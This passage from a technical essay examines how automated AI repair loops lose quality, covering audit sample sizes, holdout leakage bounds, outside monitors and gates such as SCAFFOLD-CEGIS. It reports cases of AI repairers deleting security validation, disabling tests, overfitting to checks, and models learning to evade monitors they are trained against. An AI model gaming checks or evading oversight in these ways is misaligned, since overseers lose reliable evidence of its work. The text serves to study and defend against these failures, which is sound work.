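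The method can also miss damage when each case combines many tests. Wang-Lin and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed all of its hidden tests, which averaged 23 per program. Under that rule, if a program already fails one test and an edit makes it fail five more, it is still incorrect, so the method counts no change. Recording each test separately would reveal the damage. Either way, the method counts only what the cases measure, and it needs reliable grades from before and after the repair.

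### Comparing with every earlier version

Many loops, including OpenAI's notebook example, compare each revision only with the version just before it, so small losses can add up. Suppose a loop rejects any revision that loses more than 2% of some measured property, and each round loses 1% of what remains. Every round passes, but after ten rounds only 90.4% (0.99¹⁰) of the property is left, a loss of almost five times the tolerance. Comparing each revision with the first draft would have flagged the decline in round three, when the total loss reached 2.97%.

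Medical statisticians call the problem *bio-creep*. A trial may show that a new drug is not much worse than the current one. The new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, and after several trials the accepted drug can be clearly worse than the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people that it clears), and set a tolerance of five percentage points for declines. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that declined alternated from one update to the next.

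Under a policy that compared each update only with the last approved version, specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9% and sensitivity from 78.8% to 71.5%. Both stayed near 78% under policies that compared each update with every approved version.

Comparing updates only with the first version nearly prevented that slide, but it failed in another simulation, where the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between decline and improvement. Because the first version was poor, almost any later version looked acceptable in comparison. The software ended at about 75% on both measures, compared with 80% under the policies that used every approved version. Only those policies did well in both simulations, although they were slower to approve updates when every update was a large improvement.

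A repair loop can do the same by storing its measurements for every accepted version. If the measurements are noisy, as a judging model's scores are, the developer should measure the best versions more than once, because one lucky score can set a standard that no later version meets.

### Monitors learned from normal runs

All these comparisons require someone to choose what to measure. A monitor that records many statistics of normal behaviour reduces the need for this choice. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) compared such a monitor with checks that AI agents wrote for their own programs.

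The agents wrote programs that play games, manage a simulated computing service or compile daily reports, and improved them over repeated trials. Some agents were told to write down what their program's rules relied on and to check it at every step. Selection depended only on task performance, not on the quality of these checks. The researchers then froze the programs, changed their environments and confirmed that the tasks were still possible. They counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance.

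The table covers programs written by Codex agents that had checks of their own. "Missed" is the share of failures that raised no alarm. The last column shows how often the monitor raised an alarm after a change that the program had handled.

| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by monitor | Monitor's needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
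| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Computing service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld (daily reports) | 28 | 89% | – | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The agents' checks missed more than half of the failures in four of the five tasks, while the monitor caught most of them in three. In the fifth task, Craftax, the agents' checks caught all eight failures, but the monitor was useless because it raised an alarm on 68% of days when nothing had changed. The percentages are uncertain because a few environmental changes caused most of the Seaquest failures, and the other tasks had few failures or few programs.

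To build the monitor, Cao and colleagues recorded 20 normal runs of each program. The monitor computes how often each type of object moves, appears or vanishes, and how each recorded number changes. It keeps only the ranges that also hold in normal runs set aside for testing, and raises an alarm when a later run falls outside them. None of its rules mentions divers, servers or any other feature of a particular task.

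The agents' checks could miss a failure that stopped them from running. One Seaquest program uses a submarine to rescue divers, and it checked that reaching a diver adds one to the number on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and reported no problem as rescues fell to zero. When Cao and colleagues also tracked whether the rate at which each check was confirmed stayed within its normal range, the share of missed Seaquest failures dropped from 52% to 15%. A test suite that reports only failures has the same weakness, because a test that a repairer has disabled never fails. Counting the tests that ran is an easy way to catch this.

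Checking many statistics helped more than knowing which ones to check. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics to the agents' checks reduced the share of failures they missed to 4% in both Seaquest and the computing service, and to 15% in Kangaroo. When Codex agents were told that only a failed check would call them back, their new programs missed 6% of failures in Seaquest instead of 69%, and none in AppWorld instead of 95%. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84 to 100% of failures in AppWorld.

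The monitor's main weakness is that it responds to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A simple outcome rule, which raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual number, gave far fewer needless alarms. But this rule works only if the program can observe its own success, so it cannot detect the loss of an unmeasured property.

These failures came from changes in the environment, whereas in a repair loop the program itself changes. To adapt the method, a developer could run the program's first draft and final version on the same recorded requests and compare their behaviour. For the withdrawal function, the share of refused requests would drop, and some balances would rise after a withdrawal. But the recorded requests must include some that should be refused. An intended repair, such as accepting amounts sent as text, would also reduce refusals, so somebody still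 has to decide which differences matter.

### How many audits are enough

Experts can make such judgements, but usually only on a sample of the artifacts. The sample should be random, because experts who review only an automatic judge's low-confidence cases never see its high-confidence mistakes.

The required number depends on the size of the decline. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, derives a formula from the normal approximation. If the known share of defective artifacts is *p*₀ and the developer wants to detect a rise to *p*₁, the one-sided version is

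*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The two constants set a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the expression in brackets is (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1 = 8.3, and its square gives a sample size of 69. If the earlier rate is also unknown, the experts must sample both versions, and each sample must be larger than this.

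| Defective artifacts rise from 10% to | Audits if the 10% is known | Audits of each version if both rates are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69 | 157 |
| 15% | 253 | 540 |
| 12% | 1,471 | 3,026 |

To detect a decline half as large, an audit must review about four times as many artifacts. A team that reviews 20 artifacts a month will notice a large, sudden drop in quality but not a gradual one.

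Comparing the first and final versions of the *same* artifacts takes far fewer reviews. Suppose the loop breaks 5% of artifacts and fixes none, so that defects rise from 10% to 15%. If fixes and breakages were equally likely, five changes would all be breakages only 3% of the time, so five breakages and no fixes are good evidence of harm. Reviewing about 130 pairs gives an 80% chance of finding at least five breakages and takes 260 reviews instead of 1,080.

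This calculation assumes that experts judge consistently, but often they don't. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human changes, but they rated about 85% of all the human changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so much of the inconsistency was about whether nearly acceptable work should pass. Auditors therefore learn more by asking reviewers how close the work is and what is wrong with it than by asking only for a yes or no. They can also measure how strict the reviewers are by mixing in work of known quality without telling them, as METR did.

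A cheap automatic judge can stretch a small number of audits, provided that experts measure its errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the correction, which amounts to solving Wu and colleagues' pass-rate formula for the share of valid artifacts:

*Q* = (*A* − ρ₀) ÷ (*s* − ρ₀)

*A* is the share of all artifacts that the judge accepts, *s* is the share of valid artifacts it accepts, and ρ₀ is the share of invalid artifacts it accepts. If the judge accepts 90% of all artifacts, 95% of valid ones and 60% of invalid ones, the share of artifacts that are valid is 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or 86%. Suppose the judge accepts 92% of all artifacts after more rounds. Using the old values of *s* and ρ₀, the valid share appears to have risen to 91%. But if a new audit finds that ρ₀ has risen to 80% while *s* is unchanged, the valid share has fallen to 80%. Experts therefore need to repeat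 the calibration on revised artifacts.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method whose validity depends only on the random human audits, so inaccurate judging models make it less efficient but do not invalidate the result. It is "anytime-valid", so a team can look at the results as they arrive and stop when they are clear. In simulations, the method stayed valid even when all the judging models failed together on about 8% of cases, and it needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

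### When better work makes a checker look worse

Checkers also need auditing, and one natural method can give the wrong answer. Suppose a program succeeds only if it is safe and its sums are right, and a separate checker scores each requirement. A team audits the safety checker by measuring how often it scores a random successful program above a random failed one, counting ties as half. A result of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

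The trouble is that some failed programs are perfectly safe and merely get the sums wrong. A perfect safety checker correctly gives them the same score as the successful programs, which the audit records as ties. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, express the result as

audit score = (1 − *q*) × *A*ₒ + *q* × *A*ₓ

where *q* is the share of failed programs that are safe, *A*ₒ is how well the checker separates successes from unsafe programs, and *A*ₓ is how well it separates successes from safe programs with wrong sums. For a perfect safety checker, *A*ₒ is 1 and *A*ₓ is 0.5, so the audit score is 1 − *q*/2.

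Now suppose that the programs improve, mostly by becoming safer:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful programs | 60 | 80 |
| Unsafe programs | 30 | 2 |
| Safe programs with wrong sums | 10 | 18 |
| *q* | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Audit score of a perfect safety checker | 0.875 | 0.55 |
| Audit score of a worse safety checker | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The perfect checker has not changed, but its audit score has dropped almost to chance because few unsafe programs are left to test it on. The worse checker has an *A*ₒ of 0.9, but its *A*ₓ is 0.7 because it also picks up some signs of wrong sums. Once *q* exceeds one third, the audit ranks the worse checker above the perfect one. Cieślak and Łubiński found the same pattern in stored outputs from real models. As the model improved, the audit score for a checker that was exact by construction fell from 0.833 to 0.515 on an engine-design task and from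 0.922 to 0.519 on school mathematics.

Retraining a checker in response to such an audit can make it worse. In one experiment, models designed software for processing heart signals, and a checker tested whether each design stayed within limits on memory and speed. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained this checker on recent designs, using labels for overall success. Its score for recognising designs within the limits fell from a perfect 1.000 to between 0.52 and 0.91. When the retrained checker helped to choose among 16 designs, the share of chosen designs that broke the limits rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Using labels for the limits themselves did not always prevent the loss, because the recent designs included too few violations to learn from. Adding older designs back, with those labels, kept the checker essentially perfect. The checkers were small, so the experiment doesn't show how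 much worse a language model used as a verifier would become.

The remedy is to test each checker on outputs that fail the requirement it checks. A loop's early rounds produce such outputs without extra work, and the developer should keep them because a good repairer will soon stop producing more.

### Losses that nobody has thought of

Most of these methods would miss the flaw in the amended withdrawal function, which accepts the text "nan". Held-out tests cover only the cases their writers thought of, and records of normal use are unlikely to include a customer who tries to withdraw "nan". To find the flaw, somebody has to examine the code without a checklist and ask what could go wrong.

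The first draft makes this inspection easier, because it contains anything the loop has lost. An inspector can read the original request, compare the first and final versions, and ask what each deleted part used to do. In the withdrawal function, the inspector would see that the first draft rejected all text and the final version doesn't, a clue that the final version alone wouldn't give. The inspector could then check which texts the function now accepts.

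Models can detect some of this decline. Cao and colleagues gave Codex unlabelled records from its own Seaquest programs and asked whether the environment had changed and whether the program was failing. Codex reported a change in all 120 runs from failing cases and in none of the 80 unchanged runs. It judged the program to be failing in 94% of the failing runs and, wrongly, in 9% of the runs with harmless changes. The researchers had told it what kind of problem to look for, but not which quantity to examine. On failing days in AppWorld, three open models recognised the change only 62%, 50% and 10% of the time.

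Inspecting a sample can reveal a loss only if the sample includes an affected artifact. If a loss affects 5% of artifacts, a random sample needs 59 artifacts to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. If it affects 1%, the sample needs 299. An inspector who overlooks half of the losses needs 119 artifacts at the 5% rate to have the same chance of finding one. Once the inspector finds a loss, the developer can write a test for that property and run it on every artifact the loop has produced.

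## Whether a monitor can stay outside the loop

Suppose an inspector finds that the withdrawal function accepts "nan", and the developer writes a test for it. If the developer adds the test to the loop's criterion, the repairer will probably fix the flaw, but a pass will then show only that the repairer can satisfy a test it was given. Keeping the test out of the loop means its result remains fair evidence of how the repairer treats odd input, but the repairer gets no feedback prompting it to fix the flaw.

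An *outside monitor* is a measurement whose results do not affect which revision the repairer writes, which version the loop keeps, or when the loop stops. Whether a monitor is outside depends on how its results are used, not on who produces them. A panel of experts is inside the loop if the loop acts on its verdicts. Even a readability formula can be an outside monitor, provided nobody looks at its results until the run has ended. A monitor can also be outside one run and inside the next, because a developer who reads its report after the first run and then rewrites the repairer's instructions has passed information from it into the loop.

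### Degrees of leakage

Monitors that are not fully outside the loop differ in how much they reveal to the repairer. Detailed feedback, such as a list of failed cases with the expected values, lets a repairer write code for exactly those cases. A score shows which version did better but not why. A pass-or-fail result reveals less than a score. An alarm that stops the run and sends the work to a person gives the repairer nothing to act on.

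Some developers already limit the information their loops receive. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), agents could test their programs freely on their own machines, but they could submit each solution to six hidden tests at most three times and learned only how many tests passed. Each submission therefore had seven possible results, so the first two could give an agent at most 49 pairs of results to use in its third attempt. Wahi set aside some cases before each run and extracted only the overall pass rate on them, so no model in the loop saw a held-out case or the reason for a failure.

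### The feedback dilemma

It is partly true that a monitor protects nothing if its results never change anything, and that it becomes part of the repair loop's criterion if they do.

An outside monitor cannot improve the artifact during the run, but it can inform decisions afterwards, such as whether to release the artifact or use the loop again. The human graders in the essay study by Pan and colleagues were an outside monitor. Without their scores, nobody would have known that the judge's scores were inflated.

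A monitor can intervene and still reveal very little about what it checks. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post about detecting AI models with bad goals, compares validation and training to two ways of finding a French speaker. If someone offers a prize to the first passer-by who can translate a phrase, the winner is likely to speak French. If a poster announces the phrase in advance, people look up the translation, and the winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else. Discarding a run after an alarm is like the unannounced test, and telling the repairer what triggered the alarm is like the poster.

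However, restarting the loop until the monitor raises no alarm is a form of selection, and its value depends on how many runs are sound. Suppose that 10% of runs are sound, meaning that they preserve everything that matters, and that the monitor clears 90% of these and 10% of the faulty ones. Then 9% of all runs are sound and cleared, and another 9% are faulty and cleared. The developer needs five or six runs on average to get one without an alarm, and half of the runs accepted this way are sound. That is much better than 10%, but the monitor's record is now useless as a measurement, because it shows no alarms for the accepted runs, half of which are faulty. Restarting hardly helps when the monitor is weaker and the loop is worse. In an example from the same post, 1% of candidates are good and good ones are only twice as likely to pass, so selection raises the share of good ones to just 2%.

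### A bound on what the answers leak

The downside of using a monitor can be calculated if the monitor runs the artifact on *n* held-out cases. Suppose each check gives the loop a yes or no, for instance on whether at least 95% of the cases passed.

For a version written without any information from the held-out cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading result. The measured pass rate differs from the true one by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). After *k* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^*k* possible sequences of answers. With everything else about the loop held fixed, each sequence leads to one final version, so the loop can end with at most 2^*k* different versions. The chance that any of them has a misleading pass rate is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is called a *union bound*. Setting that sum equal to δ and solving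 for ε gives

ε = √[(*k* ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) ÷ (2*n*)]

With probability 1 − δ, the measured pass rate is within ε of the true pass rate. For 1,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.05, ε is 4.3 percentage points if the loop receives no answers, 7.3 points after 10 answers and 19.1 points after 100.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general rule that the chance of a misleading result is multiplied by the number of possible answer sequences. It also applies the rule to a monitor that rarely raises an alarm. If the run ends for good at the first alarm, 100 checks have only 101 possible outcomes, because the alarm sounds at one of the checks or never. The same counting works for other kinds of answer.

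| What the loop receives at each check (1,000 cases) | Largest gap after 1 check | After 10 checks | After 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm that ends the run for good | 4.7 points | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| An alarm followed by a restart, up to five times | 4.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Pass or fail | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The exact number of cases passed | 7.3 | 19.1 | 58.9 |
| A list of the cases that failed | 59.0 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

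An alarm therefore leaks far less than a score, provided that the developer limits the number of restarts.

The bound requires that the held-out cases are independent samples of what the artifact will encounter in use, that the developer limits the number of checks in advance, and that information about the cases reaches the loop only through the checks' answers. The last condition fails if the repairer can open the file of held-out tests, or if a developer reads the failures and adds a hint to the prompt.

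Even if all these conditions hold, the bound covers only what the held-out cases test. If none of 1,000 recorded withdrawals contains "nan", the function can have a high, precisely measured pass rate and still accept "nan".

### How much overfitting occurs in practice

The union bound describes the worst case, but an attack in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a loop can lose accuracy at a similar rate. In machine-learning competitions, participants guess hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits *k* sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that get at least half of the *n* labels right, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The vote's score on these labels exceeds one half by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*), as the bound does when *k* is large. With 1,000 labels and 100 submissions, the vote would get about 57%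 of those labels right but only half of any new ones.

A repairer that is trying to do the job will usually overfit less than this. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also notes that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

Small held-out sets are a more common problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested GEPA, a tool that rewrites prompts and uses a validation set to choose among them, and measured how far its reported gains exceeded its true gains. With 64 validation items, the overstatement was 7.2 points on one classification task and 10.5 on another. With 256 items, it was 1.4 and 4.6 points. The true gains were no smaller with 64 items, so in this case the small set made the measurement less accurate without making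 the result worse.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports a stress test that deliberately used the same 20 examples to propose changes and to accept them. The average gain on those examples reached 24.4 points, while the gain on 100 separate test examples diverged from it. With 20 cases, the bound is already 30 points before the loop has received any answers.

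Wahi's largest test suite had 81 cases in the loop and 19 held out. After optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases in the loop and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi regards this as the project's only result that supports a claim of general improvement. But a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases, which is weak evidence. Wahi is right to distrust the project's other held-out sets, which had only four to eight cases, and to skip the holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

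### Holdouts that limit each answer

A developer can reduce leakage by putting a program between the loop and the held-out cases. One such program is Thresholdout, the main algorithm in Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout*. The loop submits a version, and Thresholdout compares its pass rates on the visible and held-out cases. If the two are close, it returns the visible rate, which the loop already knows, so the answer reveals almost nothing except that the version has not overfitted. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out rate with a little random noise. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering altogether. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold so that the loop cannot work out its exact value. With a threshold of 4 points, for example, a version that passes 96% of visible cases and 94% of held-out cases would usually get the answer 96%. If it passed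 only 81% of held-out cases, it would get an answer near 81%.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, where no prediction can be right more than half the time. They used 10,000 examples to choose variables and held out another 10,000. An analyst who used the ordinary holdout both to choose 500 variables and to test the result measured an accuracy of over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was close to the true 50%.

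Thresholdout can answer a huge number of queries if few of them reveal overfitting, but its formal guarantee is less practical for a repair loop because the proof requires very large samples. By the theorem's formula, 100 answers accurate to within 10 points require about 1.4 million held-out cases for each unit of the budget. For 100 yes-or-no answers, the simple union bound gives the same accuracy with about 3,700 cases. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof requires, so although Thresholdout worked, the guarantee did not apply.

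Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism is simpler. It keeps the best score so far and reveals a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if it beats the best by at least that step. With a step of 5 points and a best score of 80%, a version that scores 83% gets the answer 80%, and a version that scores 86% gets the answer 85%. The revealed score can rise at most about 20 times between 0 and 100%, so most answers repeat the previous one. For *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error of the revealed best score is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which hardly grows with the number of submissions. In the majority-vote attack, exact scores became badly biased, while scores from a version of the Ladder that sets its own step stayed close to the true ones.

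A loop that replaces its best version only after a clear improvement works much the same way, and Blum and Hardt suggest that this habit explains why reusing a holdout often does little harm. But restarts weaken the protection if each one begins with a fresh record of the best version. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so ten restarts could need about ten times as many cases as one run.

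*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* applies the same idea to agents that improve themselves. The agent learns only whether each change was accepted. The paper's method, REUSE, divides the permitted chance of error among all possible sequences of decisions, so each acceptance test stays valid even though the cases are reused.

### Sealed audits

In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) ask when a measured gain can be trusted over any number of steps. They study a model that earns reward during training when its prediction error on a fixed set of audit cases falls. The reward is signed, so the model loses reward when the error rises. If the error goes from 10 to 7, then to 9 and then to 6, the rewards are 3, −2 and 3. Their sum is 4, the overall fall from 10 to 6. If the scheme ignored increases in error, the total would be 6,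 and a model could collect unlimited reward by repeatedly getting worse and recovering.

For a finite set of audit cases, Mittal and Gupta prove that the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between measured and true error among all models that training could reach. The bound does not depend on the number of steps, because the measured errors of the models between the first and last cancel out when the rewards are added.

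The guarantee depends on keeping Δ small. The model must not be able to alter, select or inspect the audit cases, and it must not be flexible enough to memorise them. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on 24 audit cases, it appeared to gain 2.39 but actually lost 1.50. They also attacked a set of 200 cases with 8,000 queries. With exact scores, the overstatement was 3.24, above the permitted 1.64, in all 20 runs. The overstatement fell to zero when they used the Ladder, rounded the scores or released only one result. Enlarging the set to at least 3,200 cases kept it within the limit.

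A repairer can write almost any program, so Δ is likely to be large in a repair loop unless the developer also restricts the answers. A sealed audit is still inside the loop, because training uses its results as the reward. Sealing also protects only the accuracy of what the audit measures. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their result does not guarantee that the audit captures everything a deployer cares about.

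### A held-out gate in a working loop

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that repairs an AI system for answering questions about long chat histories. The loop diagnoses failures on 50 questions, and a model writes a repair, usually a new passage for the system's instructions. When a repair does well on those 50 questions, the loop tests it on 100 held-out ones and keeps it if accuracy there does not fall. In one early run, a gain of 18 points on the first 50 questions shrank to 4 on the held-out ones, so a developer who relied on the first score would have greatly overestimated the repair.

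Five later runs used different selections of questions. Four ended with held-out gains of 5 to 10 points, and the fifth ended with a gain of 1 point. The fifth run accepted six changes. One change to the instructions recorded a gain of 9 points, but the next two recorded gains of 0 and 1. The gate accepted them because its default rule allows any change that does not lower the score, and changes often meet that rule by chance. Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping when gains level off. The minimum gain would work much like the step in the Ladder.

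The same 100 questions decide every promotion, so this gate is part of the loop. The fifth run used it for seven yes-or-no decisions, which raises the union bound from 14 points to 21. This bound is pessimistic because most answers stay the same from one version to the next, but it shows how little 100 questions can guarantee. Nakajima recommends testing the finished system on a third set of questions that neither the repairs nor the gate has used.

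A third set of questions would not correct a bias in the language model that graded the answers. Every accepted repair to the instructions told the system to stop hedging and answer directly, and Nakajima points out that the grader may have rewarded confidence as well as correctness. If so, the gain would be just as inflated on fresh questions graded by the same model.

The gate also checks only overall accuracy. One accepted repair told the system to use the latest value when a fact changes. The system then miscounted how many times a user had worn a pair of shoes, because that answer required adding up several occasions. The repair passed because it fixed ten answers and broke two.

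### Keeping the test unpredictable

All these methods protect the measurement of a property someone has already chosen. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a way to protect properties the evaluator has not thought of. In their model, a company develops an AI system and an evaluator scores it, and each party knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. The paper proves that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that omits some of these, no scoring rule can guarantee the best result, because the company has no reason to work on the missing tasks.

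Their alternative is to keep the tasks private and score the system on one drawn at random. The company must then prepare for every task it believes might come up. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, it will even prepare for tasks the evaluator has never considered.

The guarantee depends on how closely the company's expectations match the tasks' real importance. The shortfall from the best system is at most 4*BD*, where *B* is the largest possible difference in score on any task and *D* measures the mismatch, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The shortfall can never exceed *B* anyway, so the guarantee is useful only if *D* is below a quarter.

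Repeated evaluation weakens the guarantee because each round reveals some of the tasks. Even for a company that starts with accurate beliefs, the bound replaces *D* with *m*/(*m* + *N*), where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *N* is the number that exist. With 400 tasks and 4 revealed per round, the bound stops being informative after 33 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks would slow this but make the scores noisier. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend adding tasks in neglected areas, which the evaluator can find through user complaints and audits. In a simulation based on 400 exam questions, the shortfall kept growing without such corrections but peaked and then declined with them. Adding good tasks is slow in practice. HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

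A developer could apply this to a repair loop by keeping a private list of properties and inspecting a random one after each run. Unlike a company, which plans for future evaluations, a repairer responds to its prompt and feedback. The private list therefore gives it no reason to take more care unless the prompt mentions the inspections, and perhaps not even then. When Cao and colleagues told agents how their checks would be used, only Codex benefited much.

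### Separate models and human reviewers

Using a different model as the monitor helps only if it detects damage that the loop's verifier misses. Suppose the verifier and the monitor each miss 20% of damaged artifacts. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If the monitor instead misses 80% of those the verifier misses, 16% get past both, and the monitor adds little. Models from different companies may have been trained on similar text and may favour the same confident style, so using another company's model doesn't guarantee that the two will make different mistakes. A developer can estimate the overlap by counting how many deliberately damaged artifacts both models accept.

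The audit that found Wahi's placeholder rubric supports the case for human review, because nobody had listed that problem. But human review is slow and expensive, and a loop can optimise for reviewers' approval. Truong and colleagues note that LMArena, which ranks models by its visitors' votes, is vulnerable to the biases of the people who choose to take part. If reviewers send comments to the repairer, their preferences become part of the criterion, like any other feedback. Human review is therefore most informative when reviewers see the finished work and the repairer never sees their comments.

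Training a model directly against a monitor can make the monitor uninformative, because the model may learn to evade detection instead of avoiding the fault. But *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about the French speaker, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that those left out of training determine what developers can still measure. The test for "nan" belongs in the loop, because the developer knows about the flaw and wants it fixed. To keep measuring how the repairer treats odd input, the developer then needs a test that the loop has not used, such as checking whether the function accepts the text "1_0", which Python reads as 10.

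## Limiting what a revision may change

Audits and outside monitors detect a loss of quality after the loop has caused it. A developer can also prevent some losses by restricting the loop, and the main restrictions suit different causes of decline.

| Restriction | Cause of decline it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A gate that discards harmful revisions | Any cause, but only for properties the gate checks | It discards some useful work too |
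| A limit on the size or place of edits | Plain damage, and a rewritten criterion if the tests are off limits | The loop cannot make large improvements |
| A wider or varying criterion | Omission, and some verifier error | More judging, with more chances for the judge to be wrong |

### Discarding a revision instead of repairing it

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o revise 24 small Python and Java programs that do security-sensitive work, such as querying a database or checking a login. It revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, which made 96 chains of revisions. In 43.7% of the chains, Semgrep, a static analyser, found more vulnerabilities after the last revision than in the original program. When the prompts explicitly asked for stronger security, the figure was still 28.6%. That percentage is approximate, because each kind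 of prompt had 24 chains and seven of 24 would be 29.2%.

An analyser also misses some removed safeguards. When a user asked a model to simplify one program, the model deleted `validate_user_input`, which checked users' input before it reached the database. The database queries were still in a safe format, so Semgrep reported nothing new.

The SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system tries to prevent such deletions by listing the code that must survive. Each round works as follows:

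1. A program searches the current code for security-critical elements, called *anchors*. It looks for function names that begin with `validate_` or `sanitize_`, for lines such as `raise ValueError`, and for functions that stand between user input and a risky operation such as opening a file. It also applies standing rules for each type of program.
2. The repairer revises the code, with the anchors and any lessons from earlier failures in its prompt.
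3. The revision must pass four gates. It has to pass all the tests, add no serious Semgrep warnings, stay within a budget of added and deleted lines, and keep the important anchors.
4. If it fails, the repairer receives a report of what went wrong and tries again. When the retries run out, the loop keeps the previous version.
5. Another model turns repeated failures into advice for later rounds, such as not to delete functions whose names contain "validate".

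Chen and colleagues compared this system with simpler protections, using GPT-5-Nano as the repairer. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the first and last versions for security flaws that Semgrep cannot detect, such as missing validation. Its findings did not affect the loop.

| Protection | Chains with more serious Semgrep warnings | Chains with more hidden security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
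| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system | 0% | 2.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a Semgrep gate makes hidden losses more common, perhaps because a clean scan leads the model to make larger rewrites. Their data give this little support. The percentages are consistent with 96 chains per method, which would mean hidden losses in 20 chains with the gate and 12 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The loop with the gate also changed slightly fewer lines than the unprotected one. The full system's result, about 2 chains compared with the unprotected loop's 12, is much harder to explain by chance.

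The system's gate discards any revision that adds serious Semgrep warnings, so no accepted revision can add them. The Semgrep gate alone gives the same guarantee, but a fifth of the chains that used only this gate still gained hidden flaws. Anchors extend the protection to code that the search identifies as important. However, an anchor that records only a function's name and parameters can miss a loss, because it stays intact if the repairer empties the function's body. Reliability has no gate other than the tests. In unprotected runs with GPT-5-Nano, reliability problems such as unfinished methods and unreleased resources increased in 42.5% of chains. Chen and colleagues do not report the corresponding figure for the full system.

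Discarding revisions also slows the work. The full system completed 77% of the requested revisions, while the unprotected loop completed all of them. Without the lessons from earlier failures, the system completed only 66%.

### Requiring progress and preservation

A gate that only rejects revisions that break something will accept a revision that improves nothing. *WebWorld* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two gates in a loop that repairs interactive web pages. A model looks at the page and names a fault, and a program turns the fault into a condition that a browser can test. To pass the *progress gate*, a revision must change that condition from false to true. To pass the *preservation gate*, it must keep every condition that earlier rounds established. If it passes both, later revisions must preserve the new condition too.

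In one example, a finance dashboard, one round established that clicking "Today" activates a filter. The next round made the totals match the filtered rows. The gate would have rejected this improvement if it had broken the filter. Across all pages, the browser checks accepted 42,860 revisions and rejected 24,350.

To test the gates, Wu and colleagues trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model, each on the revisions that a different rule accepted. They then scored the pages each copy wrote for the 400 web-page tasks in HTMLBench-400.

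| Training data | Overall score | Functional tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pages, without repair | 44.5 | 34.1% |
| Repairs accepted without browser proof | 44.9 | 31.0% |
| Repairs accepted without the preservation gate | 46.0 | 31.9% |
| Repairs that passed both gates | 49.3 | 40.6% |

The model trained on pages repaired without the preservation gate passed fewer functional tests than the model trained on raw pages. This suggests that many revisions made visible progress while breaking something else. But each model was trained only once, and the tests measured the models, so they do not show how much the repairs damaged the pages themselves.

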